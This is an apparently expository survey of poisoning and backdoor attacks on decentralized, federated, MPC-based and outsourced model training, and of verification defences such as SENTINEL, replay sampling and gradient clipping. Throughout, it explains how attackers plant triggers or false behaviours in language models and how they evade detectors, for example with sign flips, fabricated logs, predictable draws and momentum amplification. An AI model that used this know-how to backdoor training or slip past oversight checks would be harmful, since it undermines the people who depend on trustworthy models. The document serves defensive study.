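$$k\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}} = \sqrt{k(G-k)}$$

For a group of 12, this is highest at six poisoned answers, which agrees with the advice of Blagoev and colleagues to fill half the group with poisoned answers and the other half with gibberish. Poisoning one-fifth of the group still gives 80% of the maximum effect. If all 12 answers earned the reward, every $\hat{A}$ would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

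They tested four attacks on language models with 1.5 billion parameters. One of the four machines in each run was malicious, and the machines trained for 100 rounds on 32 questions per round, with 12 answers to each. All results are averages of five runs:

- In the first attack, the malicious machine began its mathematical reasoning with the words "All hail to the thief". After about 40 rounds, nearly all the answers from honest models contained the phrase.
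- In the second, it submitted solutions in which 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 made 5. The honest models copied the error in about 90% of cases.
- In the third, its programs imported a software library that an attacker could control. More than half of the honest models' programs came to include it. The attacker could keep the library harmless until someone deployed the model.
- In the fourth, it had the current model write 80 solutions to each question and submitted the longest correct one. The honest models' answers more than doubled in length, which would make the finished model expensive to run.

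Blagoev and colleagues report that the attacks also succeeded on models with 3 billion parameters. They tried two attacks with the correct answers hidden from the workers, and both still worked. The malicious machine solved each question several times and used the most common result as the answer.

When few machines were malicious, the way the work was divided affected how well the attacks worked. If every machine contributes some answers to each question, the attacker controls only part of each group of answers, and the attack with the phrase failed when malicious machines supplied very few of them. If machines answer different questions, the attacker controls entire groups and can also choose questions that suit the attack. In that setup, the false arithmetic spread almost as well with a smaller share of malicious machines as with a larger one.

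Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. The first works when all machines have the same model, and checks whether each word of an answer was among the model's 50 most likely words at that point. This stopped the phrase and the software library, but not the false arithmetic or the long answers. The false arithmetic probably passed because "5" is among the 50 most likely continuations of "2 + 2 =", and the long answers passed because the model had generated them.

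The second defence used a larger language model, with 14 billion parameters, as a judge. Any answer the judge rated wrong or malicious lost its reward. This also stopped the phrase and the library. The false arithmetic spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it, and the long answers still got through. A length limit would restrain those, but it could also cut off honest answers to hard questions.

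The judge also rejected about a quarter of the good solutions. When it had to give a verdict without reasoning first, it accepted 95% of the good solutions but missed 86% of those with the planted phrase. A judge more than twice as large accepted 96% of the good solutions and missed 37% of those with the phrase. None of the attackers knew about the defences or adapted to them, so these results are little guide to how well the judge would catch an attacker who writes answers to fool it.

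### What clients and servers can prove

A dishonest server can do more damage than any worker. With the original nine honest gradients, it could discard 0.44, 0.47 and 0.51 as outliers and report an average of 0.363. It could also ignore the gradients and publish any model it likes, or send different models to different clients. A client that knows only its own gradient can't detect any of these attacks.

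*SoK*, a 2026 survey by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, sets out what each side of a federated run would have to prove. It compares 13 systems that provide evidence through cryptographic proofs or secure hardware. The table lists each claim and how many systems support it.

| Who makes the claim | What it asserts | Main attack it addresses | Systems out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | The data match an earlier commitment | Use of unauthorized data | 2 |
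| Client | The update results from the declared training | False updates, or none of the work done | 6 |
| Client | The update obeys declared limits, such as a maximum size | Extreme updates | 5 |
| Client | The evidence belongs to this round | Resubmitting an old update | 1 |
| Server | It admitted exactly the clients that passed the checks | Dropping or adding clients | 2 |
| Server | It combined the updates by the declared rule | Replacing the shared model | 10 |
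| Server | Everyone sees the same result | Showing clients different models | 3 |

No system in the survey supports all seven. The claim that an update is within declared limits is much weaker than the claim that it came from the declared training, because a client can make up an update within the limits without doing any training. A maximum size would exclude the $-7.6$ from the example but accept the 0.363. Proof of correct training on committed data would exclude both, but it would still accept honest training on poisoned examples.

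Limits on size are useful mainly because privacy measures can stop the server from examining individual updates. In secure aggregation, clients add random masks that cancel out in the total. For example, one client adds 5 to its value and another subtracts 5. The server gets the correct sum but not the separate values, so it can't take their median or run Krum. In ACORN, one of the systems in the survey, each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is within the limits, which reveals nothing else about the update.

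The kind of evidence determines who can check a claim. In zkFL, the server publishes on a blockchain a proof that it added up the updates correctly. Each client's encrypted update is part of the proof's public input, so the client can check that the server included it. In SecureFL, clients use secure hardware to check that the server is running the expected program, so they must trust the hardware's manufacturer. VerifiableFL produces records for an outside auditor to examine after the run. Rizzini and colleagues left out several older schemes partly because their checks rely on secret values that only participants receive, so a regulator couldn't perform those checks.

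The claims also differ greatly in how much time they add to training. In VerifiableFL, with four clients training the small language model GPT-2, evidence of correct local training added 866 seconds per round, while evidence of correct averaging added 5 seconds and protection against resubmitted updates added 0.7 seconds. This helps explain why ten systems cover the server's averaging and only six cover the clients' training. Some of those six handle only very simple models or check only part of the training. The survey describes several of the less time-consuming claims as neglected, since most systems could add them with little overhead.

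None of the 13 systems fully prevents a Sybil attack, in which one person registers many clients. Sybil attacks also undermine robust averaging, because its guarantees depend on the share of machines that are corrupt. An attacker who adds eleven clients to a run with ten honest ones controls the median. Rizzini and colleagues suggest requiring deposits, setting quotas or verifying identities before clients can join.

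## What changes when each machine holds only part of the computation?

Volunteers can train a model too large for any one of their machines if each machine holds only a few of the model's layers. In this arrangement, called pipeline-parallel training, the organizer divides the model into stages of one or more consecutive layers and gives each stage to a worker. The first worker runs a batch through its layers and sends the outputs, called activations, to the second worker, and so on until the last worker computes the loss. The workers then compute gradients in reverse order. Each worker receives an activation gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each activation it sent, and uses it to compute the gradient for its own parameters and the activation gradient for the worker before it.

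Suppose three workers each hold one parameter and multiply whatever they receive by it. The parameters are 2, 0.5 and 3, the input is 1, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(y-2)^2$, where $y$ is the final output. The table shows what happens when the second worker flips the sign of one of the signals it sends.

| | All honest | Worker 2 flips its activation | Worker 2 flips its activation gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
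| Activation from worker 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Final output | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient for worker 1's parameter | 1.5 | −7.5 | −1.5 |
| Gradient for worker 3's parameter | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Workers 1 and 3 do every calculation correctly, but after the false activation, worker 3's parameter moves five times too far and worker 1's moves the wrong way. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the cascading effect. Anyone who examined only worker 3's output would see −3 where they expected 3, and might blame worker 3. The false activation gradient does less damage because it reaches only the earlier stages.

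In larger runs, several workers hold copies of each stage and run different batches through it. They then average their parameter gradients, and a median or Krum could help with that step. But these rules can't protect the signals between stages. Workers at different stages hold different layers, so their signals aren't comparable. Workers at the same stage send comparable signals, but each signal belongs to its own batch, and replacing them all with their median would give the later stages identical input for different texts. Robust averaging could even discard worker 3's distorted gradient as an outlier, penalizing an honest machine and leaving the dishonest one in place.

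### How SENTINEL monitors the signals

*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) simulated two simple attacks, in which a malicious stage flipped the signs of its activations or sent random numbers backwards. The obvious defence is to have a second worker repeat each computation. This catches every false signal, but Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that it halves the speed of training, since 160 of 320 workers would only be checking the others. Repeating only a random sample would take less computation, but some attacks ruin a run within a few steps, before a random check is likely to find them.

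Their own system, SENTINEL, developed at Pluralis Research, instead sends every signal through trusted machines called verifier nodes, which look for unusual values. A verifier keeps a running average $m$ of the activations at each stage,

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,\bar{h}_t$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is the average over that stage's workers at step $t$. It does the same for activation gradients, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It then compares each worker's signal with the running average from the step before, using four measures of distance:

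- The mean absolute difference is the average gap between corresponding entries.
- The normalized Euclidean distance rescales both signals to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the squared gaps.
- The sign flip ratio is the share of entries with opposite signs.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both signals onto random directions and measures how far the values would have to move for the two distributions to match.

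Suppose the running average is $(2, -1, 0.5, 1)$. One attacker triples this signal and another reverses its signs. Both altered signals have a mean absolute difference of 2.25 from the average. The reversed signal has a normalized distance of 4 and a sign flip ratio of 1, but the tripled signal scores zero on both, so a verifier using only those two measures would miss the tripled signal. In a test with many kinds of attack, Dolatabadi and colleagues got a final loss of 3.83 with all four measures together. The mean absolute difference alone gave 3.88, and each of the others alone gave more than 6.

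The verifier sets its thresholds from the distances it has recently accepted as honest. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are their lower quartile, median and upper quartile, it flags a worker whose distance $\Gamma$ satisfies

$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3 - q_1)$$

for any of the four measures. For quartiles of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 and a $k$ of 1.5, it accepts distances between 0.55 and 1.45. A signal can thus look suspicious by being too close to the average as well as too far from it. The verifier adjusts $k$ to keep the share of false alarms near a chosen level, and the thresholds change with the model as it trains.

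Each violation adds a point to the worker's counter, and 100 clean steps in a row remove one. The verifier bans a worker at five points, or immediately if a distance is about 100 times over the threshold. A worker could therefore misbehave once every 101 steps indefinitely without being banned, although the verifiers would limit the damage each time.

When a verifier flags a false activation, it warns the verifiers at later stages. They stop evaluating workers on that batch so that they don't flag honest workers for the false input they received. During the backward pass, the verifiers send the affected workers the running average of the activation gradients in place of the real ones. But if a verifier flags more than half of the workers at a stage, it treats the result as a natural change in the data and withdraws the flags. A dishonest majority at a stage could therefore make the verifier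 accept its false signals as normal.

### What the verifiers catch

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, split into 16 stages with eight workers each. At the stages open to attack, a quarter of the workers were malicious. The attackers sent constants or random numbers, changed the size or signs of the true signal, added noise, or sent old signals. They also adapted *A Little Is Enough* to send noise within the range of honest variation. The table gives the loss after 5,000 steps, which was 3.82 without an attack.

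| What the attackers send | False activations, no verifiers | False activations, SENTINEL | False gradients, no verifiers | False gradients, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.83 |
| Random numbers | 7.78 | 3.83 | 9.60 | 3.82 |
| The signal from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| The true signal plus noise | 3.89 | 3.83 | 10.81 | 3.83 |
| Noise within the honest range | 7.68 | 3.83 | 4.18 | 3.94 |
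| All signs reversed | 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 1% of signs flipped at random | 4.67 | 3.83 | 3.98 | 3.99 |

SENTINEL caught nearly all the attackers who sent false activations, usually within six or seven steps, about as fast as a limit of five violations allows. It caught none of those who flipped or reversed the signs of gradients.

There is a likely mathematical reason for this failure. Suppose a share $p$ of the entries in an honest signal already has the opposite sign to the running average. If the attacker flips a random share $s$ of the signs, the new share is

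$$p(1-s) + (1-p)s = p + s(1-2p)$$

Activation gradients vary a lot from batch to batch, so their running average is probably close to zero and $p$ is close to one half. The second term then nearly vanishes, and flipping any number of signs barely changes the ratio. Flipping signs also hardly changes the other distances, because the average is near zero. Activations, however, tend to keep the same sign across batches, so their $p$ is lower. If $p$ is 0.1, flipping a tenth of the signs nearly doubles the ratio, to 0.18.

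The largest model had about 4 billion parameters and was split into 22 stages across 176 workers. At most stages, three of the eight workers were malicious and sent various kinds of false activations. The verifiers banned 69% of the attackers, and about one in twenty of the workers they banned was honest. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. But on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, SENTINEL missed every attacker who added noise to activations, and when attackers sent old activations, most of the workers it banned were honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues had done little tuning for that model.

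Most of these runs, including the largest, simulated the workers on one to three computers with eight GPUs each. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model for 2,500 steps on 128 separate machines rented from Amazon. The verifiers banned two-thirds of the attackers and no honest workers, and training continued normally. In this run, a batch could go to any worker at the next stage. This keeps the machines busy, but it also lets an undetected attacker eventually distort the running averages of all 32 verifiers, which might then ban the honest workers at that stage.

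### Do missed attacks matter?

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that an attack weak enough to escape detection is also too weak to do much harm. Their proof limits how large the true gradient can be, on average, over $T$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla L(w_t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{L_0 - L^*}{\alpha T} + \frac{C\zeta^2 + D\sigma^2}{\alpha}$$

Here $L_0$ is the starting loss, $L^*$ is a lower limit on the loss, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise from random batches. The constants $\alpha$, $C$ and $D$ depend on the training settings. The largest error that undetected workers can cause in the parameter gradient is $\zeta$, which is proportional to the detection threshold. As training continues, the first term shrinks to zero and the second remains. Training therefore reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat, and a stricter threshold guarantees a flatter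 region.

The guarantee can be weak for early stages, because $\zeta$ also includes the product of the factors by which all later stages can magnify an error. If each of ten later stages can magnify it by a factor of 1.5, the product is almost 58. The proof also assumes a fixed threshold, while SENTINEL's thresholds change with recent signals.

Across more than 75 experiments, the attacks that raised the loss most were generally also the easiest to detect. But the missed sign flips are an exception to the claim that undetected attacks do negligible harm. With random flips in 1% to 30% of the gradient entries, the protected model finished with a loss between 3.94 and 3.99, up to 0.17 above the honest result. The largest gap is more than 20 times the standard deviation measured between runs with different random seeds. A model with that gap is far better than one from a ruined run, but it gives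 the correct next word a probability about 16% lower than the honest model does, on a geometric average.

Planted behaviours are a more serious problem for this argument because both the proof and the experiments concern the ordinary loss, which a backdoor with a rare trigger hardly changes. A model can reach a flat region of the loss and still contain a backdoor. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not test any planted behaviours, and they list backdoors among the threats that SENTINEL does not address.

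Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a worker can plant a backdoor from a middle stage, without access to the training text or the model's answers. They fine-tuned a language model with one billion parameters on conversations about finance. Four workers each held a quarter of the layers, and one gradually introduced a change to its own layers that it had prepared in advance. The loss on held-out examples stayed close to that of an honest run, but when a dangerous request contained the trigger, the share of safe responses fell from 80% to 6%. The backdoor still worked more than 60% of the time after the model was trained further to refuse such requests.

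Ersoy and colleagues did not run their attack against SENTINEL, so nobody knows whether its verifiers would detect the change. Their setup had only one worker per stage, so there were no honest copies to compare it with. A slow change might escape detection by a running average that shifts with it, but comparison with honest copies of the same stage could reveal the altered one. The experiment covered only fine-tuning of one small model.

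### What the organizer has to trust

SENTINEL requires the organizer to control several parts of the run. The verifiers must be honest, since a dishonest one could alter any signal or accuse any worker. Verifiers are fairly cheap because they don't need GPUs. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that renting one costs about \$0.15 an hour, compared with \$1.21 for a worker. Honest machines must also run the first layer, which receives the training data, and the last two, where a worker could falsify the labels or the loss.

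For the first 1,000 steps, all workers must be honest so that the verifiers can learn what normal signals look like. In the researchers' example, an organizer starts training a 40-layer model on 40 of its own machines and later admits 280 volunteers to hold seven more copies of the model. In their tests, starting verification earlier caused more honest workers to be wrongly flagged, because signals change quickly at the start of training.

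Fewer than half of the workers at every stage may be malicious, which is a stronger condition than an honest majority overall. If the organizer assigns workers to stages at random, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that the condition holds everywhere with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ when the total number of malicious workers $b$ satisfies

$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}$$

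where $p$ is now the number of stages and $d$ the number of workers at each. For 16 stages of 100 workers and an $\epsilon$ of 5%, the formula allows 528 malicious workers out of 1,600. For 16 stages of eight workers, the size of their main experiments, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. The risk at that size is real. If each worker has an independent 25% chance of being malicious, at least one of the 16 stages will lack an honest majority about 86% of the time. The experiments avoided this by fixing the number of attackers at each stage.

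Attackers who act together are also harder to catch. In the main experiments, only a quarter of the attackers were active at once. SENTINEL remained effective until about 60% of them attacked at once, after which it flagged many more honest workers. It caught every attacker that tracked the running average itself and pushed its signals steadily in one direction. But without verifiers, this attack raised the loss to about 7.8, as high as sending random activations did, so the result is weak evidence about patient attackers who make much smaller changes.

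### Training on secret shares

SENTINEL's verifiers have to see the signals they compare. In secure multi-party computation, several servers train a model together without any of them seeing the data or the parameters. Hospitals could use this to train a model on their combined records without showing them to one another. Each hospital splits every number into random-looking shares and gives one to each server. With two servers, it could split 7 into 12 and −5. The servers can add two hidden numbers by each adding its own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them.

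A passively secure protocol keeps the data private as long as every server follows the rules, even if some try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. An actively secure protocol also protects against servers that break the rules. Many systems use only passive security because it is faster. Their designers often argue that an established company wouldn't risk its reputation by cheating, because the damaged model's poor accuracy would expose the cheating.

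*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) shows that a server can cheat with little effect on accuracy. In nearly all passively secure protocols, a dishonest server can add an error $\varepsilon$ of its choice to the result of a multiplication, so that the servers end up with shares of $xy + \varepsilon$ instead of $xy$. It has to choose $\varepsilon$ without knowing $x$ or $y$, but it can still push the parameters in a chosen direction throughout training, because much of each gradient consists of products.

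In their experiments, backdoors worked on 90% to 100% of inputs with the trigger, and accuracy on ordinary data fell by at most about four percentage points. The dishonest server could also make it much easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In another attack, it targeted California in a model trained on census data from five states. With a small neural network, accuracy fell by 7.2 points for California and 2.7 for the other states. Jagielski and colleagues used small models and simulated the protocols with ordinary numbers instead of running them on real shares. They expect the attacks to work on larger models, but did not test this.

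Actively secure protocols would stop all of these attacks, but Jagielski and colleagues say they are significantly slower, without giving a figure. A faster option is to use active security only for the step that turns the model's final outputs into probabilities, which took less than 1% of the computation in one earlier system. This would prevent the attacks on privacy and fairness that exaggerate the gradients of chosen examples, but not the attack that planted the backdoors.

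Jagielski and colleagues also consider checking a random fraction $a$ of the multiplications. If the attacker alters $n$ of them, the checks catch at least one with probability $1-(1-a)^n$. One of their backdoor attacks altered about 1.5 million multiplications, so checking one in 50,000 would almost certainly expose it. At the same rate, an attacker who needed to alter only 1,000 would escape 98% of the time. They don't yet know how to build such a protocol, because the simple designs either save no time or let the servers learn in advance which multiplications will be checked.

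## How much of a run must be replayed to catch tampering?

Suppose that a share $s$ of the segments in a training record would fail a replay, and that the verifier replays $k$ segments chosen at random. The first choice lands on a sound segment with probability $1-s$. The verifier never picks the same segment twice, so each sound one leaves fewer for the next choice, and the later probabilities are slightly lower. The record therefore passes with probability

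$$\Pr[\text{pass}] \le (1-s)^k$$

If a tenth of the segments are corrupt and the verifier replays ten, the bound on the chance of missing the tampering is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Getting it below 5% takes $k \ge \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.9 \approx 28.4$, or 29 segments. In general, if a fraction $s$ of the segments are corrupt, replaying about $3/s$ of them gives a 95% chance of detection, so a run with 1% corrupt segments needs about 300. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so when a tenth of the segments are corrupt, replaying 29 is enough whether the run has a thousand segments or a million.

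These odds work well against a provider who wants to save computation. The provider in the earlier example, who skips 30% of the work, loses money if the verifier catches the fraud more than 25% of the time, and replaying a single random segment catches it 30% of the time.

The odds of detection are much worse when only one of the $K$ segments is corrupt. If the verifier replays $k$ segments chosen at random, the chance of finding the corrupt one is $k/K$. With 29 replays in a run of 1,000 segments, that is 2.9%, and a 95% chance would take 950 replays. Berghoff considered five false segments among 2,500, with 50 replayed, and found that the attacker escapes about 90% of the time. If the provider can plant a backdoor within one segment, a customer who needs a 90% chance of catching it would have to replay 90% of the run.

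Berghoff points out that the trainer can also lie about the number of steps in a segment. A segment recorded as 50 ordinary steps might really contain 5,000 steps on poisoned data. The verifier could respond by favouring segments where the weights moved unusually far, but the trainer can then alter the neighbouring checkpoints so that the movement appears spread over 20 segments. This hides the jump but makes all 20 segments false, which raises the chance of detection in the example from 2.9% to about 44%.

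### When the trainer may learn the draw

Both formulas apply only if the trainer can't predict which segments the verifier will choose. If the verifier derived the choice from the hash of the training record, a trainer who had faked a tenth of the run could keep changing irrelevant bits of the record and recomputing the hash until the choice missed every faked segment. Each attempt would have a 35% chance of success, so this would take about three attempts on average. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the hash of the next block on a blockchain, which doesn't exist yet when the trainer commits to the record.

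Their own scheme still has a timing problem, which they acknowledge. The trainer commits one epoch at a time, learns which of that epoch's segments the verifier wants, and deletes the rest. For one of their networks, with 300,000 parameters, this cuts storage from 2.3 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. But the total number of draws is fixed at ten, so after the tenth, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. On average, ten random draws leave the last eleventh of a run unchecked, and the trainer can invent that part without risk of being caught.

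The bound therefore holds only if the trainer commits to the whole run before seeing any of the draws. To keep the storage savings, Nguyen and colleagues propose, but have not implemented, checking each segment independently with the same small probability. The trainer could then learn nothing about later draws from earlier ones, though the total number of replays would vary.

### What gradient statistics can show

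Replay requires checkpoints. The other layer of SciCheck needs only summary numbers that the trainer logs at every step, such as the loss, the length of the gradient and the share of its entries that are positive. The verifier trains a reference model under the same plan and compares the submitted log with the log from that run. Nguyen and colleagues apply three tests to the log. A neural network trained on the reference log looks for abnormal sequences, another test looks for stretches copied from one epoch earlier, and the third uses a quantity called the effective signal:

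$$\eta = \frac{\bar{g}^2}{q}, \qquad \bar{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i, \qquad q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i^2$$

In this formula, $\eta$ is the effective signal, not the learning rate. It is 1 if all the gradient entries are equal and 0 if they cancel exactly.

Flipping signs leaves $q$ unchanged. Since random flips with probability $s$ multiply the expected value of each entry by $1-2s$, they do the same to the mean $\bar{g}$. The effective signal contains the square of the mean, so

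$$\mathbb{E}[\eta'] = (1-2s)^2\,\eta + \frac{4s(1-s)}{n}$$

The last term comes from the randomness of the flips and is at most 0.00001 in a network with 100,000 parameters. Flipping 10% of the signs therefore cuts the effective signal to about 64% of its honest value, flipping 30% cuts it to 16%, and flipping half of them removes nearly all of it.

The verifier rejects a run if its average effective signal is less than a fraction $\rho$ of the reference run's. If honest runs typically reach a fraction $r$, the test catches sign flips once $s$ exceeds

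$$s^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{\rho / r}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.4$ and $r = 0.9$, this is about 0.17. In the experiments, the limit was between 0.14 and 0.18. The test caught every run with 30% or 50% of the signs flipped. With 10% flipped, it caught none of the runs on two of the three kinds of network and 29% of those on the third.

The formula also implies a blind spot that Nguyen and colleagues did not test. Flipping 90% of the signs reduces the effective signal no more than flipping 10% does, and flipping all of them leaves it unchanged, even though training then increases the loss. The logged loss would reveal this if the log is accurate.

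A dishonest trainer has no reason to keep a true log. Nguyen and colleagues tried three anomaly detectors on fabricated runs, in which the trainer stopped early and filled the rest of the log with copies of the last genuine epoch plus a little noise. With each detector, a random fabricated run scored as more suspicious than a random honest run at most 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The detectors use only the submitted numbers, and those numbers came from real training. The noise also defeated the test for copied stretches.

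A trainer could use the same trick for other attacks, tampering with one run and submitting the log of another, honest one. The verifier could make this riskier for the trainer by recomputing the statistics for each replayed segment and comparing them with the log. Nguyen and colleagues leave this check to future work.

### How SciCheck performed

Nguyen and colleagues tested both layers on three small networks. One separated interesting particle collisions from background events, one distinguished cats from dogs in small photographs, and one, an autoencoder, learned to reproduce images of handwritten digits. Each came in three sizes, from about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The main experiment included 1,620 training runs, some honest and some dishonest.

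The dishonest trainers flipped the signs of some gradient entries, trained on some examples with wrong labels (or inverted images, for the autoencoder), or skipped the last steps of training. Each attack affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the entries, examples or steps. The verifier replayed ten segments of 50 steps each. For skipped segments, the trainer committed the last genuine checkpoint as both start and end. The recorded weights therefore did not change but the replayed ones did, so the mismatch $e$ was exactly 1.

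| | Collisions | Cats and dogs | Autoencoder | Bound $(1-s)^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest runs rejected | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | |
| Runs with flipped signs or wrong data accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% | |
| Runs with 10% of steps fabricated accepted | 38% | 47% | 31% | 35% |
| Runs with 30% of steps fabricated accepted | 2% | 4% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Runs with 50% of steps fabricated accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

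Replay exposed every run with flipped signs or wrong data because those attacks changed every segment. Wrong labels count as tampering here because the declared dataset had the correct labels.

The 47% for cats and dogs is well above the bound, mostly because of bad luck. Replay alone passed 22 of those 45 runs. In 21 of the 22, the ten draws missed every fabricated segment, whereas 13 or 14 such runs would be expected. In the other run, the verifier drew a partly fabricated segment, but the segment's first 35 steps were genuine, so the mismatch was only 0.58, below the verifier's tolerance of 0.65. The tolerance was this loose because honest replays of that network also differed from the record.

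Nearly all of the verifier's accuracy came from replay. Nguyen and colleagues measure accuracy by F1 score, which is 1 for perfect decisions and would be 0.40 for a verifier who rejected every run. Both layers together scored 0.97, 0.91 and 0.98 on the three networks. Replay alone matched those scores on two networks and did slightly better on cats and dogs, where the effective-signal test rejected some honest runs. The statistical tests alone scored only 0.56, 0.43 and 0.61, even after the researchers tuned the thresholds for each network.

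The statistical layer also accounted for most of the verification time. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, mainly because the verifier had to train the reference model. Replaying ten segments took at most 1.4 seconds. For the 300,000-parameter collision network, it took 0.38 seconds, compared with 24.8 seconds for training. A verifier could save most of the time by relying on replay alone, but would need another way to set the tolerance, which SciCheck also takes from the reference run.

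None of the attackers adapted to the checks, for instance by forging a record designed to pass replay. The scheme as described also doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run, so a trainer could commit segments from an honest run and hand over a different model. To prevent this, the verifier could check that the hash of each segment's final weights matches the hash of the next segment's starting weights, and that the last segment's final hash matches the hash of the delivered model.

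Ten draws would still usually miss tampering confined to one segment. They would find it 12% of the time in the cats-and-dogs run, which had 83 segments, and 1.5% of the time in the collision run, which had about 660.

### Limiting what one step can do

In *GOAT* (2020), Asvadishirehjini and colleagues tried to make short attacks useless. A fast but untrusted GPU computes the gradients. A protected part of the main processor, which the machine's operator can't alter, clips them by reducing any entry that exceeds a limit $c$ to $c$, then applies them to the weights. It also recomputes a random sample of the steps.

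Under plain SGD with learning rate $\alpha$, clipping each gradient component to magnitude $c$ limits how far a parameter can move in one step to $\alpha c$, so an attacker must corrupt at least $D/(\alpha c)$ steps to move it by a distance $D$. With $c = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each step moves a parameter by at most 0.05, and taking the two-parameter network from $(1.0, -0.5)$ to $(5, 5)$ needs 110 steps instead of one. If the verifier checks each step independently with probability 5%, the attacker escapes detection with probability $0.95^{110}$, or about 0.4%. Clipping does not change the honest update, because the true gradient of $(0.4, -0.2)$ is within the limit.

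To have a 99.9% chance of catching an attack with $M$ false steps, the verifier must check each step with a probability of about $6.9/M$. The fraction of the run that must be replayed therefore depends on how many false steps a successful attack needs.

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues measured this with backdoors in networks that classified handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs. Their attacker trained honestly at first, then switched to batches containing poisoned images until the backdoor worked. The attacker then returned to honest training and resumed the attack only if the backdoor faded. Attacks at randomly chosen steps failed. The attacker usually needed the fewest steps when the model had already learned its main task but the learning rate was still fairly high.

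*GINN* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2022), the published successor to *GOAT*, added a test on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes. In this test, about half of a network's 21 million parameters were retrained while the attacker taught it to assign triggered images from 10 or 50 classes to one target class.

| Classes attacked | Clipping limit | Accuracy on ordinary images | Backdoor success | False steps | Check rate for 99.9% detection |
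|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 or 5 | 71% | 100% | 280 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 57% | 99% | 2,540 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 2 or 5 | 71% | 93% | 181 | 3.8% |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 57% | 92% | 1,380 | 0.5% |

The strict limit forced the attacker to corrupt about eight or nine times as many steps, but even without an attack, it reduced the model's accuracy to about 61%, compared with 72% under a looser limit. On CIFAR-10, the same strict limit hardly reduced accuracy when the learning rate was well chosen.

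### Where the clipping argument is weak

Raising the limit from 2 to 5 changed none of the ImageNet results, which suggests that neither limit restrained the attacker. This attacker sent genuine gradients computed on poisoned images, so the 181 and 280 steps are how long that kind of poisoning took to work. Someone who controls the GPU can instead send any vector within the limit. At the experiment's initial learning rate of 0.05, a limit of 2 on each entry lets one false step move every weight by up to 0.1. With a common method of random initialization, the weights in the retrained convolutional layers start with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a single step could replace most of them. At the strict limit, moving a weight by 0.02 would take 800 steps, so only that limit gives the protection the argument needs.

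A momentum factor of 0.9 can multiply the effect of a false gradient by ten. The attacker in the small example would then need to falsify only 11 steps instead of 110, and the chance of escaping detection when 5% of steps are checked would rise from 0.4% to 57%.

Under Adam, the clipping limit $c$ may hardly matter, because the optimizer divides by the typical size of recent gradients. If the honest gradient entries for a parameter are tiny and the attacker sends one at the limit, the usual settings move the parameter by about 3.2 times the learning rate at that step and about 32 times in total as the momentum fades, whatever the value of $c$. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues used Adam for the digits and traffic signs and momentum for CIFAR-10, so their step counts include some of these effects, but their attacker did not choose gradients to exploit them.

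An attacker can also keep every deviation within the verifier's tolerance, so that even the steps the verifier checks will pass. If each of 10,000 gradients deviates by 1% of the clipping limit in the same direction, the deviations add up to the equivalent of 100 gradients at the full limit in that direction. Neither clipping nor checking more steps prevents this.

The trusted processor's speed also limits how often it can check. In the tests of *GINN*, it trained one common network on about 1.5 images a second, while the GPU managed about 60. One check therefore took as long as 40 training steps, and the processor could keep up only if it checked at most 2.5% of them. Catching the 181-step attack required checking 3.8%. A faster test for matrix multiplication, which compares the two sides after multiplying both by a random vector, sped up the checks on this network only slightly. Asvadishirehjini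 and colleagues estimate that, overall, their method is 2 to 20 times as fast as training entirely on the trusted processor. They acknowledge that catching an attack of fewer than 70 steps would require checking more than 10% of the steps in a million-step run, but consider such a short attack unlikely under strict clipping.

### A budget for small deviations

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines clipping and random checks to enforce differential privacy, which guarantees that no single person's record has much influence on a model. The trainer has to clip each example's gradient and add random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might be tempted to leave it out while still claiming to protect its users.

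In this system, the trusted processor keeps the weights and the optimizer state and generates the noise. The GPU first commits to its gradient for the step. The processor then decides at random whether to recompute that gradient, usually with a probability of 10%, and only afterwards reveals the noise. It decides independently for every step, so a trainer who watches the checks can't learn which later steps will be checked. At a 10% checking rate, the probability that fifty clearly false gradients all escape detection is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

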